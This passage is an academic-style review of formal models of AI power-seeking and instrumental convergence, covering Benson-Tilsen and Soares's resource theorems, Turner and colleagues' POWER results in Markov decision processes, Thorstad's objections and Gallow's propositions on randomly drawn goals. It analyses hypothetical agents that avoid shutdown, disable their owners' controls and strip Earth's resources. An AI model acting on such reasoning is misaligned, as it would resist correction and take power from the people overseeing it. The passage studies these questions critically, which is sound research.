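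When *h* has a positive weight, the agent's behavior can be sensitive to the weights and the starting state. It may burn a 0 in a region it values highly and keep a 1 in a region it values less, because a 0 adds nothing to its utility. But it will never finish with two 0s in *h*, since it could always burn one to change the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that whatever weight the agent gives to *h*, it does not leave *h* alone. They add that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so people are unlikely to be happy with a region the agent has pushed to an extreme.

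Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into that region, which is not obviously bad for humanity. In the last row of the table, resources do move into the human region, as he predicts. But the agent in that row improves *h* by its own standard, and would change the 0 to a 1 even if the residents preferred the 0. A larger weight makes the agent work harder for the state it ranks highest, which helps the residents only if they rank the states similarly. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that human and machine preferences will differ. In the Bit Universe, any such difference comes from choosing an agent that wants only 1s.

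### Why the model is a small world

Gallow applies the term "small world" to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, though they don't use it themselves. An outcome in this model is a final state of the universe, and different strategies can lead to the same one. In the Bit Universe, the agent can burn two bits in either order and reach the same final state, so it can't prefer one order to the other. It also can't care how long the work took, or whether it obtained its energy by trade or by force, unless the final state differs as a result.

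The model also excludes some of the remedies Thorstad proposes, such as constraints against certain harmful trade-offs, or an instruction to ignore acts that people would probably judge catastrophic. It excludes them because an agent with such a constraint cares about which act it performs, as well as the outcome.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also simplify by dividing the universe into regions. They wanted to represent an agent that values part of the universe only as a means, so that they could answer the claim that an agent with no interest in the human region would ignore it. This required actions the agent could take independently in each region and a goal that splits into one part per region. They concede that this is not entirely realistic, because real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that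 results resting on so many assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

A modeller could relax the restriction to final states by including in the meadow's state a record of everything the agent has done there, at least for strategies of limited length. An agent that dislikes drilling would then give lower values to states whose record includes drilling. It would no longer be indifferent to the meadow, so Theorems 1 and 2 would not apply to it. Theorem 3 still would, because the dislike is now part of how much the agent cares about the region. If drilling is the only way to raise the factory's value from 10 to 14, and it lowers the meadow's value by 3, the agent drills. If it lowers the meadow's value by 5 instead, and the agent cares about nothing else there, the agent leaves the meadow alone.

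### How many agents are indifferent?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents will have a strong incentive" to take actions that produce more resources than they consume. Their model has no probability distribution over goals, so "most" has no exact meaning. With a distribution like Gallow's, in which each outcome's value comes independently from a continuous range, exact indifference has a probability of zero. An indifferent agent would need exactly equal values for every state of the region, and even two such values have zero probability of being equal.

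Theorems 1 and 2 therefore cover almost none of the agents in such a draw. They are more relevant to an agent whose designers gave it a short, explicit goal, since an agent that values only paperclips is indifferent between meadows that contain equally many paperclips. Thorstad finds the result for such agents plausible but hardly new. He compares how they would treat humanity to how he treats the coffee beans he grinds every morning.

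The case for randomly drawn goals therefore depends on Theorem 3. A goal drawn outcome by outcome would also almost never split into a sum over regions, but a small change to the proof fixes this. We value each result for the factory as if the meadow were in its worst state, and measure how much the agent cares about the meadow by the most that a change in the meadow's state could ever add to the total. The comparison between taking nothing and drilling then works as before.

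The theorem's condition can hold much less often when a region has more possible states. In the example where the agent sums its values over regions, the gain from the oil is 4. Suppose the agent's values for the states of the meadow are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10. If the meadow has only two possible states, their values differ by less than 4 in 64 percent of cases. If it has ten, the highest and lowest values differ by less than 4 only about once in 600 draws. Theorem 3 does not predict what the remaining agents will do, though some of them would still disturb the meadow because they prefer it with an oil well. A much larger gain would restore the prediction. The theorem therefore supports convergence most strongly where an agent can achieve a great deal elsewhere with resources from a region it cares little about.

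### Earth's biosphere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that Earth is a region of this kind for a superintelligent machine with no preferences about humans. They accept that far more resources may be available elsewhere, as Tipler argued, and that collecting sunlight may well be easier in the asteroid belt. But an agent can exploit both the asteroids and the Earth. To show that it would spare the Earth, one has to argue that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, even for an agent already exploiting everything else.

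Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible. Each square meter of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the chemical energy in the living matter on it averages on the order of 100 million joules. Humans have easily extracted more from these resources than they used up in doing so, and a far more capable system should be able to do the same. On these figures, the living matter holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so over any long period most of the gain would come from covering the land with something that collects light.

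The reply to Tipler is sound within the model, because an agent that cares only about the final state can finish with the asteroids and come back for the Earth later, when its equipment is idle. But an agent that minds delay might never think the return trip worthwhile. People might also resist, and taking the Earth could then use up a lot of resources.

The answer to Waser also depends on how powerful the agent is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent would trade with humans if trade were the easiest way to get resources from them, and they think it reasonable to assume that it would be for a machine not much more powerful than humanity. But if a machine gained what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", and could get far more by rearranging the human region than by trading with it, then in their model it would do so unless its goal gave it a reason not to.

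### Limits the authors concede

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. Its agent always finds the best strategy, which in a realistic environment would require something close to omniscience. Practical systems rely on shortcuts and approximations, and they accept that their results may have little bearing on which strategies a particular system will find. They claim only that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate one would very likely do so too, provided it could work out how. They hoped that a model of limited agents would show when dangerous behavior begins and might reveal other convergent means, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational.

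The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, with no body or hardware in any region that could be damaged. This makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to study. A modeller can represent death by specifying that if certain regions enter certain states, the agent's later actions have no effect. Faster thinking can be represented by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it obtains some resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such devices somewhat ad hoc. They nevertheless conclude that powerful AI systems are likely to have incentives to preserve themselves as well as to amass resources. The three theorems concern only resources, so they support the claim about self-preservation only if a modeller adds such rules.

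Other agents raise a similar difficulty, because the model can include them only if the main agent has some general method for predicting the results of its actions in the regions they occupy. Humans who might bargain, hide or fight back would enter the model only as part of the rule for how their region changes.

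## A proof from options: the model of Turner and colleagues

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent wants resources because the rules specify what resources allow it to do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves a version of instrumental convergence in a model without resources. Its agent only moves from state to state, and for most goals its best plan is to go where it will have more options.

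Alexander Turner, the lead author, was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. The paper addresses a dispute over whether very capable reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can, would seek power. Some researchers expected them to, while others thought this expectation attributed human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues argue that the tendency can come from the structure of an agent's environment, without any instinct for power.

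### A world with eight states

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues first describe this world without rewards so that they can compare which actions would be best under many different goals. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number that the agent collects at every step it spends there.

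Their main example has eight states and no chance events. From the starting state, the agent can switch itself off, enter a left room or enter a right room. It can never return to the start.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Off, L0 or R0 |
| Off | Off |
| L0, the entrance to the left room | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0, the entrance to the right room | R1 or R2 |
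| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |

The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 for as long as it likes but has to leave L2 immediately.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about the future, because a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. The *visit distribution* of a policy records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state:

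f(s) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s at step t), summed over all steps from 0.

Suppose γ is 0.5, and the agent goes from the start to R0, then to R1, and stays there. It spends 1 unit of discounted time at the start, 0.5 in R0, and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 in R1. The value of the policy is the sum of these times, each multiplied by the reward for that state:

V = Σ f(s) × R(s), summed over all states.

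Two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good for every goal, so we can treat visit distributions as the agent's options. From the start state it has eleven: in one it is switched off, in four it goes left, and in six it goes right. Some can never be the only best option. For example, moving back and forth between R1 and R2 can't beat staying in whichever has the higher reward.

### How often an act is best

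The *optimality probability* of an act is the chance that a goal drawn from some distribution has an optimal policy that takes that act. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. An agent with a discount rate close to zero cares almost entirely about the next state. Off, L0 and R0 are equally likely to have the highest reward, so each opening act is best for a third of goals.

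At the other extreme, an agent may maximise its average reward over the long run. Rewards it collects before reaching its final state or cycle do not affect this average.

| What the agent maximises | Switch off | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the next step | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Long-run average reward | 24% | 29% | 47% |

Going right is best for the patient agent because the right room has two states where it can stay. In the left room, it can either stay in the one state that allows it or move between L1 and L2, which is worth the average of their rewards.

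These percentages depend on the distribution of goals. If we knew that the agent's goal rewarded only L1, going left would certainly be best. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim about most goals that does not depend on a particular distribution.

### POWER

They also wanted to say when an act seeks power. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is one prominent view among philosophers. The value of the best policy from a state, V*(s, γ), measures how well an agent in that state can achieve one goal. Averaging over a distribution of goals gives a measure of how well it can achieve goals in general. After two adjustments, this becomes the quantity they write as POWER:

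POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns the total of future rewards, which can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into a weighted average on the same scale as the rewards.

With independent rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.5, three of the states compare as follows.

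| State | What the agent can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay off | 1/2 |
| L1 | Stay, or move back and forth between L1 and L2 | about 0.61 |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay there | 2/3 |

An agent that is off collects the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average. An agent in R1 can collect the higher of two randomly drawn rewards, which is 2/3 on average.

From L1, the agent moves back and forth between L1 and L2 if L2 has the higher reward, and otherwise stays in L1. Moving back and forth means spending two thirds of its future discounted time in L2 and one third in L1. In both cases, its future is worth two thirds of the higher reward plus one third of the reward for L1. The higher reward averages 2/3 and the reward for L1 averages 1/2, so POWER in L1 is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.61. A more patient agent has less POWER in L1, because its share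 of time in L2 is smaller when it moves back and forth. As that share falls towards a half, POWER in L1 falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58.

One act seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER. Like Sharadin's account of promoting a goal, this definition compares acts with each other. A patient agent gains or loses little POWER by making a move it can easily reverse. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

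POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If that distribution assigns probability 1 to the agent wanting only to be off, then Off has the highest POWER of any state.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The proof compares each goal with its permutations. A permutation of a goal has the same list of rewards but assigns them to different states. The *orbit* of a goal is the set of all its permutations. For example, a goal that rewards only Off is in the same orbit as a goal that rewards only R1. Distributions over goals also have orbits, formed by permuting the states in the same way.

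Turner and colleagues call one act better than another for most goals if, in every orbit, the first act is strictly better for at least as many goals as the second is. This definition can be met even when the two counts are equal, or when the acts are equally good for nearly every goal in an orbit.

For example, suppose an agent maximises average reward and can reach four lasting end states, one of which is being shut down. The rewards for these states are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, so it is best for a quarter of the orbit, and one of the other end states is best for the remaining three quarters. The result would be the same for any four distinct rewards. With nine other end states instead of three, shutdown would be best for only a tenth of the orbit.

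Goals that reward some end states equally behave differently. Suppose the agent likes three of the four end states equally and dislikes only the fourth. In one of the orbit's four goals, the agent dislikes shutdown and has to avoid it. In the other three, shutdown is as good as anything else the agent can get. Avoiding shutdown is therefore strictly better under one goal, and shutdown is strictly better under none. By the paper's definition, most goals in this orbit favour avoiding shutdown, although three of the four give the agent no reason to resist it.

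This method has the advantage of applying to a single known goal as well as to a distribution over unknown ones. But it gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be likelier than others to describe a real system's goal, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may still be hard to choose a permutation that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects that they need a separate argument for this difficulty. Without one, he thinks, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment.

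### More options at every discount rate

The theorem about options compares two acts available in the same state, here called the wide act and the narrow act. The main condition is that the options after the wide act contain a *copy* of the options after the narrow act. This means that swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every visit distribution that begins with the narrow act into one that begins with the wide act.

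Two conclusions follow for every discount rate, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to its present state after the narrow act, then the wide act seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow either act only by taking one of those acts (or an equivalent one) immediately, then the wide act is optimal at least as often for most distributions of goals.

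If the wide act also has an extra option that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse claims are false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. A related theorem compares states instead of acts. If one state's options contain a copy of another state's undominated options, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions.

In the eight-state example, going right is the wide act and going left is the narrow one. Swapping L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 turns the four left-hand options into four of the six right-hand options. The other two have no left-hand counterpart because they end with the agent staying in R2, and the agent can't stay in L2.

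The proof uses the same swap on goals. Suppose a goal makes going left strictly better than going right. After the swap, the right room offers everything the left room offered before. The left room now offers only what four of the right-hand options offered before, so going right must be strictly better. Swapping again restores the original goal, so no two left-favouring goals become the same right-favouring goal. Goals that favour the left therefore can't outnumber goals that favour the right.

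Goals that send the agent left can be outnumbered, because some goals send it right both before and after the swap. Suppose a patient agent's goal gives L2 a reward of 1, R1 a reward of 0.9, and every other state 0. The agent can be in L2 only every other step, for an average reward of 0.5, so it does better by going right. After the swap, R2 has the reward of 1 and L1 has 0.9. The agent can stay in R2, so it still goes right.

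In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example. Before going shopping, you can call a friend to ask for a ride or to say that you hate them. If you insult them, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except get a ride. Turner also called the condition delicate, because one set of options must fit exactly inside the other. He suspected that changing a probability by 0.0001 would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but he had not proved it.

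The theorem does not cover shutdown in the eight-state example, although Thorstad presents it as implying that, at every discount rate, going left is better than switching off for most goals. An agent that goes left has to pass through L0 before it can settle anywhere, while an agent that switches off reaches its final state at once. The left-hand options therefore contain no copy of the option of being off.

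The claim is also false. One counterexample is a goal that gives one state a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1, for an agent that discounts the future at any rate between 0 and 1. This goal has eight permutations. If Off has the 0, going left is better. If L0 or L1 has it, switching off is better, because an agent in the left room can't avoid either state. The two acts tie in the other five cases. Switching off is therefore better under two permutations, and going left under only one.

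### Where a patient agent ends up

Turner and colleagues prove their result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward, which depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Six long-run patterns are possible from the start of the example. The agent can stay in Off, L1, R1 or R2, or divide its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns, a larger and a smaller one. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller, and the patterns in both sets must share no states with any remaining pattern that could be uniquely best for some goal. Then, for most distributions of goals, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an optimal pattern.

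A corollary applies to any state in which the agent can stay. If the agent could reach at least one other such state, then for most goals, ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often as ending up in the first. If it could also reach a third, the reverse claim is false. Having another such state to reach is a much easier condition to satisfy than an exact match between two rooms, because the agent's route to each state and the time it takes do not matter.

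Shutdown is special because the agent can't leave it. A robot may pause in the middle of a room and then go on to something else, so the corollary doesn't imply that it will avoid that spot. But an agent that enters a permanent off state stays there, so it has to avoid that state to end up anywhere else.

The paper applies this to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The researchers keep the rules of the game but replace its score with other reward functions. Avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most of these reward functions, because a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run patterns, while one who dies immediately can reach only a single final screen.

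The result for perfectly patient agents extends only partly to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an act that seeks strictly more POWER at a rate of 1 still does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the result about which acts are optimal also extends to such rates.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

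An appendix to the paper gives a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents always go where they have the most POWER. In the example, an agent that goes north can eventually reach every lasting end state it could reach by going northeast, plus one more. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4, and the state to the northeast has 2/3. But going northeast is optimal for two thirds of goals.

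Turner explained a similar case on AXRP. An agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one could increase its power by spending some time upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place too. But for most destinations, it would do better to leave straight away. POWER averages how well the agent can do across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can raise it even when the upgrade isn't optimal for most goals.

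The upgrade is useful in general but not worth the delay for most goals, which is close to Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. The theorems show that seeking POWER tends to be optimal at particular kinds of forks, where the agent must choose between two separate sets of end states and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

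Another appendix covers agents that don't know how to use their options. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The paper describes an agent whose number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In one state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a different state, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

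POWER is greater in the state with three end states. But an agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly never find the two rare ones. The appendix therefore gives a second measure, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal instead of the best possible policy. For a patient agent at the start of this example, with independent rewards between 0 and 1, the measure is 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 if it can reach the three end states that are easy to find, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state.

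### Why they used this model

Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable model of a highly intelligent agent, and point out that reinforcement learning researchers aim to bring learned policies closer to optimality. MDPs are a standard model in that field, and a finite MDP allows exact comparisons between sets of options.

Turner said on AXRP that when a concept confuses him, he looks for the smallest example that still confuses him. In earlier research, he had tested whether penalising agents for changing how well they could achieve randomly generated goals would stop them from causing damage. The penalty worked in small simulated environments, but he could not explain why random goals had anything to do with damage that people care about. He began studying small MDPs to find out, and realised that he was also studying instrumental convergence.

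Turner and colleagues acknowledge the model's limits. In most real tasks, the agent can observe only part of its situation. Learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform people. Irregular chance events can make it hard to find one set of outcomes that contains an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but write that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner said on AXRP that the paper alone should not greatly change anyone's view of the real-world risk, although he also described later work that extends the results to agents that choose imperfectly.

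He also discussed whether people could specify all the permuted goals. Designers usually reward features, such as points scored, instead of assigning a separate number to every state. Permuting a goal built from features may produce a goal that can't be expressed in those features. In that case, people may be unable to give the agent the permuted goals that the proof relies on.

### In what sense the model is small

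Gallow's term "small-world" fits the eight-state example less well than it fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because switching off, going left and going right lead to separate sets of states. If an outcome is the sequence of states the agent visits, each outcome can result from only one of these first acts, which makes the first decision grand-world by Gallow's definition.

The model restricts the agent's goals. In a grand-world decision, a goal could give each of the eleven options its own value, but in this model the rewards of the seven states after the start determine all eleven values. The agent can't like being in R1 only if it got there through R2. It also can't prefer moving between R1 and R2 to staying in either, even though a person might enjoy the variety.

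In this example, lifting the restriction makes the result stronger. Suppose each of the eleven options gets its own value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Switching off is then best for one goal in eleven, going left for four in eleven, and going right for six in eleven. So a grand-world description does not always remove a tendency found in a simpler one.

A still more detailed description does remove it. The formal model has the same list of actions in every state, and in Off they all have the same result. If the list has three actions and outcomes record even the ineffective ones, every opening act can be followed by three sequences of actions over one step, nine over two, and so on, whether or not the agent is off. No opening act then leads to more outcomes than another. Turner said on AXRP that instrumental convergence disappears, at least in worlds without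 chance, if goals can assign any value to any complete history of actions and observations. Just as many goals then favour going left as going right. He concluded that a great deal depends on the terms used to specify the goal.

The theorem about average reward is more straightforwardly small-world. It describes an outcome only by its long-run pattern, and many policies lead to the same pattern. An agent that ends up in R1 gets the same average whether it went there directly or spent a million steps in R2 first. Any harm it does on the way also leaves the average unchanged, unless the harm leaves a permanent trace in the states it ends up in.

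The result also depends on how the model distinguishes final states. Filan asked on AXRP what would happen if *Pac-Man* always finished with the same "game over" screen, with no score and no picture of the maze. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive, because every game would lead to the same final state, even though nothing before the ending had changed. He suggested using agents that discount the future slightly, since they would still care about what happened before the final screen.

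### From options to disempowerment

In the paper's discussion section, Turner and colleagues make claims that go beyond what their theorems prove. They imagine real agents that maximise average reward and say these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also conjecture that optimal agents with discount rates near 1 tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

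Thorstad objects that an argument for catastrophe needs this conjecture, and the theorems do not establish it. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown explains why people might be unable to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. It would try if disempowering humanity were the only way to avoid shutdown, but the paper does not argue that it is.

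Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will need as many resources as possible, both to use them and to prevent people from using them against it. He replies, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people may remove options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

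The second is to appeal to POWER directly. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner partly agrees, and said on AXRP that seeking power is not intrinsically bad and that even a goal we would endorse might require it. He thinks the danger is that relatively few of the goals that lead an agent to seek power would also lead it to use that power well.

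The theorem supports the conjecture only where taking control from people gives an agent access to many more end states than cooperating with them does. Suppose an agent under human supervision can settle into any of three end states, and could reach one more by disabling its owner's controls. If the four rewards are distinct, the agent has a positive reason to disable the controls only when the extra state is the best of the four, which is true for a quarter of the permutations. If disabling the controls added nine end states instead of one, the proportion would be nine in twelve, or three quarters. The answer also depends on how the modeller counts end states. Thorstad exploits this weakness with a case called Dreamland, in which retiring to count sheep gives the agent access to a large number of end states.

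Turner's main reply is that power is scarce. He argued on AXRP that people already compete for power because it is useful for most goals, so few easy ways to gain it remain unused. He therefore expects that many of the straightforward ways for an AI system to gain power would involve taking it from somebody.

He supported this with a preliminary result from work with Jacob Stavrianos on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. They extended POWER to several players and found that the players' total POWER is at least the constant sum of their payoffs. It equals that sum only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two bad chess players can both have the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing perfectly. As they improve, their total POWER falls, and it reaches the constant sum once both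 play as well as possible.

This makes the conjecture more plausible for contests over a fixed prize. But it assumes that one player's gain is another's loss, which is a large part of what Thorstad wants defenders to show. Filan pointed out that someone who invents the computer and sells it also gives other people more power. Turner had no formal result for such games. He suggested that several AI systems might still seize power destructively, even if they would all prefer a plan that benefits everyone, because none of them could trust the others to follow it. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

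## Results for grand-world decisions: Gallow's five propositions

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so their agent can't care how it reached a state. Gallow removes this restriction because he thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. He lets Sia's goal assign any number to any complete outcome, which includes the act that led to it.

Gallow asks what we can predict about Sia without knowing her goal. He draws a goal at random and asks which acts it would make rational. He distrusts the alternative of thinking up a few goals and checking whether each would make resources useful, because people tend to project their own desires onto an alien mind. He does not also draw the decision at random, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions Sia could face.

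### Drawing a goal at random

The model has a finite number of outcomes, W₁ to W_N. Let Dᵢ be the value of outcome Wᵢ under Sia's goal. Each Dᵢ is a random number, and Gallow's three main conditions are that the Dᵢ all have the same mean μ, are distributed symmetrically around it, and are independent of each other. He also assumes that each Dᵢ comes from a continuous range, which rules out exact ties between outcomes. When all these conditions hold, he calls Sia's desires "sampled randomly". If every Dᵢ also comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, he calls them "sampled normally".

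The conditions allow Sia to care much more about some outcomes than others. For example, D₁ might range from −1 to 1, and D₂ from −1,000 to 1,000. But because the means are equal, we can't expect her to dislike delay, effort or death. She is just as likely to enjoy them. Gallow uses the time it takes to become rich to show that useful things may not be worth pursuing, but in his own random draw, that time doesn't count against any act on average.

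### Comparing two acts

According to Proposition 1, if at least some outcomes have different probabilities under two acts, A and B, then infinitely many goals make A better than B, and infinitely many make B better than A. Because these probabilities differ, some set of outcomes is more likely under A than under B. If every outcome in that set has a value of *x*, and every other outcome has a lower value, *y*, then A has the higher expected utility. There are infinitely many choices of *x* and *y*, and the same argument works with A and B swapped.

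Even if an act beats each alternative for some goal, there may be no single goal for which it beats them all. The uncertain act in Certain and Uncertain Acts is an example. Proposition 2 shows that this cannot happen in grand worlds, where for any act, infinitely many goals make it better than every alternative. The proof assigns a value of *x* to every outcome that includes the act and a lower value, *y*, to every other outcome, so the act is worth *x* and each alternative is worth *y*.

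Neither result counts against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what most goals favor. According to Proposition 3, if Sia's desires are sampled randomly, she is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A.

Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but there is a shorter argument. The difference between the two expected utilities is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(Wᵢ) − P_B(Wᵢ)] × Dᵢ, summed over all outcomes.

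Replacing each Dᵢ with 2μ − Dᵢ reflects the goal around μ. Because the numbers in square brackets add up to zero, this reverses the sign of the difference without changing its size. Any goal that favors A therefore has a mirror image that favors B by the same amount. Independence matters here only because it makes the two goals equally likely. The result would also hold if similar outcomes had similar values, provided each goal was still as likely as its mirror image.

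It follows that no single act can be the unique best choice for more than half of all goals, since the best act has to beat each alternative. Instrumental convergence can still hold, as the shop robot shows. Cleaning beats switching off for half of the robot's goals, and so does stocking the shelves. The robot stays on if either job beats switching off, which is the case for two thirds of its goals.

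Proposition 3 also applies to Turner and colleagues' eight-state world. If the rewards are independent and uniform, either of any two policies is equally likely to beat the other, yet a patient agent goes right for 47 percent of goals and switches off for 24 percent. Both results are compatible with Proposition 3. Since the agent's decision is a small-world one, Gallow's sceptical result can't come from the size of the world alone.

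### Acts that leave less to chance

When there are three or more acts, they can differ in how often each is the best. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the *magnitude* of its probabilities:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²), summed over all outcomes.

An act with one certain outcome has a magnitude of 1, and the magnitude falls as an act spreads its probability over more outcomes. According to Proposition 4, if Sia's desires are sampled normally, the less an act in a grand-world decision leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be best.

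This is because averaging pulls values towards the middle. An act with one certain outcome has the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes will usually have a value close to μ, because the good and bad outcomes offset one another. In general, Sia's expected utility for an act follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ‖P_A‖, and an act with a wider curve is more likely to have the highest expected utility.

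Gallow illustrates this with three curves of different widths, whose acts are best for about 38, 33 and 29 percent of goals. Three acts with one, two and four equally likely outcomes give these percentages:

| Number of equally likely outcomes | Magnitude | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

The curves are symmetrical, so each act is also the worst of the three just as often as it is the best.

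To prove the proposition, Gallow writes the probability that the first of *n* acts is best as an integral:

∫ φ(x) × Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖P₂‖) × … × Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖Pₙ‖) dx.

φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(c) is the probability that a draw from it is below c. Raising ‖P₁‖ makes the Φ factors larger when x is positive and smaller when x is negative, although Gallow argues that it makes every factor larger. The proposition still holds for three or more acts, because the gain at each positive x is larger than the loss at −x. With two acts, the gain and the loss cancel, and each act is best half the time, as Proposition 3 requires.

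Gallow doubts that this tendency supports Bostrom's list of convergent means. He sees no reason why gathering resources should generally leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose after becoming more intelligent. If she is very disruptive, her death might even make the future more predictable.

### A minimum probability for every act

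According to Proposition 5, if Sia's desires are sampled randomly and she faces a grand-world decision with *n* acts, her probability of choosing any given act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose the acts are A, B and C. By Proposition 3, A beats B with probability 1/2. A's beating B is evidence that A has a high expected utility, but it is no evidence about C, because the acts share no outcomes in a grand world. The probability that A also beats C is therefore at least 1/2, so the probability that A beats both is at least 1/4. Each further act multiplies the bound by 1/2, which makes it 1/8 for four acts and 1/512 for ten.

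An act can come very close to this minimum if it spreads its probability over a huge number of outcomes. Its expected utility is then almost exactly μ. It is therefore best only when every alternative is worth less than μ, and each alternative has a 50% chance of that.

The bound means we can't rule out any act in a grand-world decision, even a destructive one. If Sia has three options and one is to exterminate humanity, a random goal would lead her to choose it at least a quarter of the time. If she also has a hundred harmless options, the bound becomes negligible. The bound therefore depends heavily on how the modeller divides what she can do into separate acts.

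### Which results need a grand world

| Proposition | What it establishes | Assumption about goals | Needs a grand world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some goals favor A over B, and others B over A | None | No |
| 2 | Some goals make A better than every alternative | None | Yes |
| 3 | A and B are equally likely to beat each other | Sampled randomly | No |
| 4 | Leaving less to chance makes an act more likely to be best | Sampled normally | Yes |
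| 5 | Every act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen | Sampled randomly | Yes |

The shop robot shows how Proposition 4 can fail in a small world. Switching off leaves nothing to chance, while cleaning fails one time in ten. But if the robot's three values are drawn from the same bell curve, cleaning is the best plan more often than switching off is. "Nothing done" is a possible outcome of all three plans, so their expected utilities are not independent.

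We can make the decision grand-world by giving separate values to failing at cleaning, failing at stocking and being switched off. The robot then has five outcomes instead of three.

| Plan | Best in the small world | Best in the grand world |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on and clean | 39% | 34% |
| Stay on and stock | 28% | 31% |
| Switch off | 33% | 35% |

Switching off becomes the most likely of the robot's three plans, as Proposition 4 predicts. But the robot's overall chance of staying on falls only from 67 to 65 percent, because the other two plans both begin with staying on.

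### Choosing a plan or choosing step by step

Gallow considers two ways an agent that makes several choices in a row can relate its present choice to its later ones. A *resolute* chooser picks the best contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another act looks better later. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards, predicting what it will want to do at each later stage and treating that prediction as fixed when deciding what to do now.

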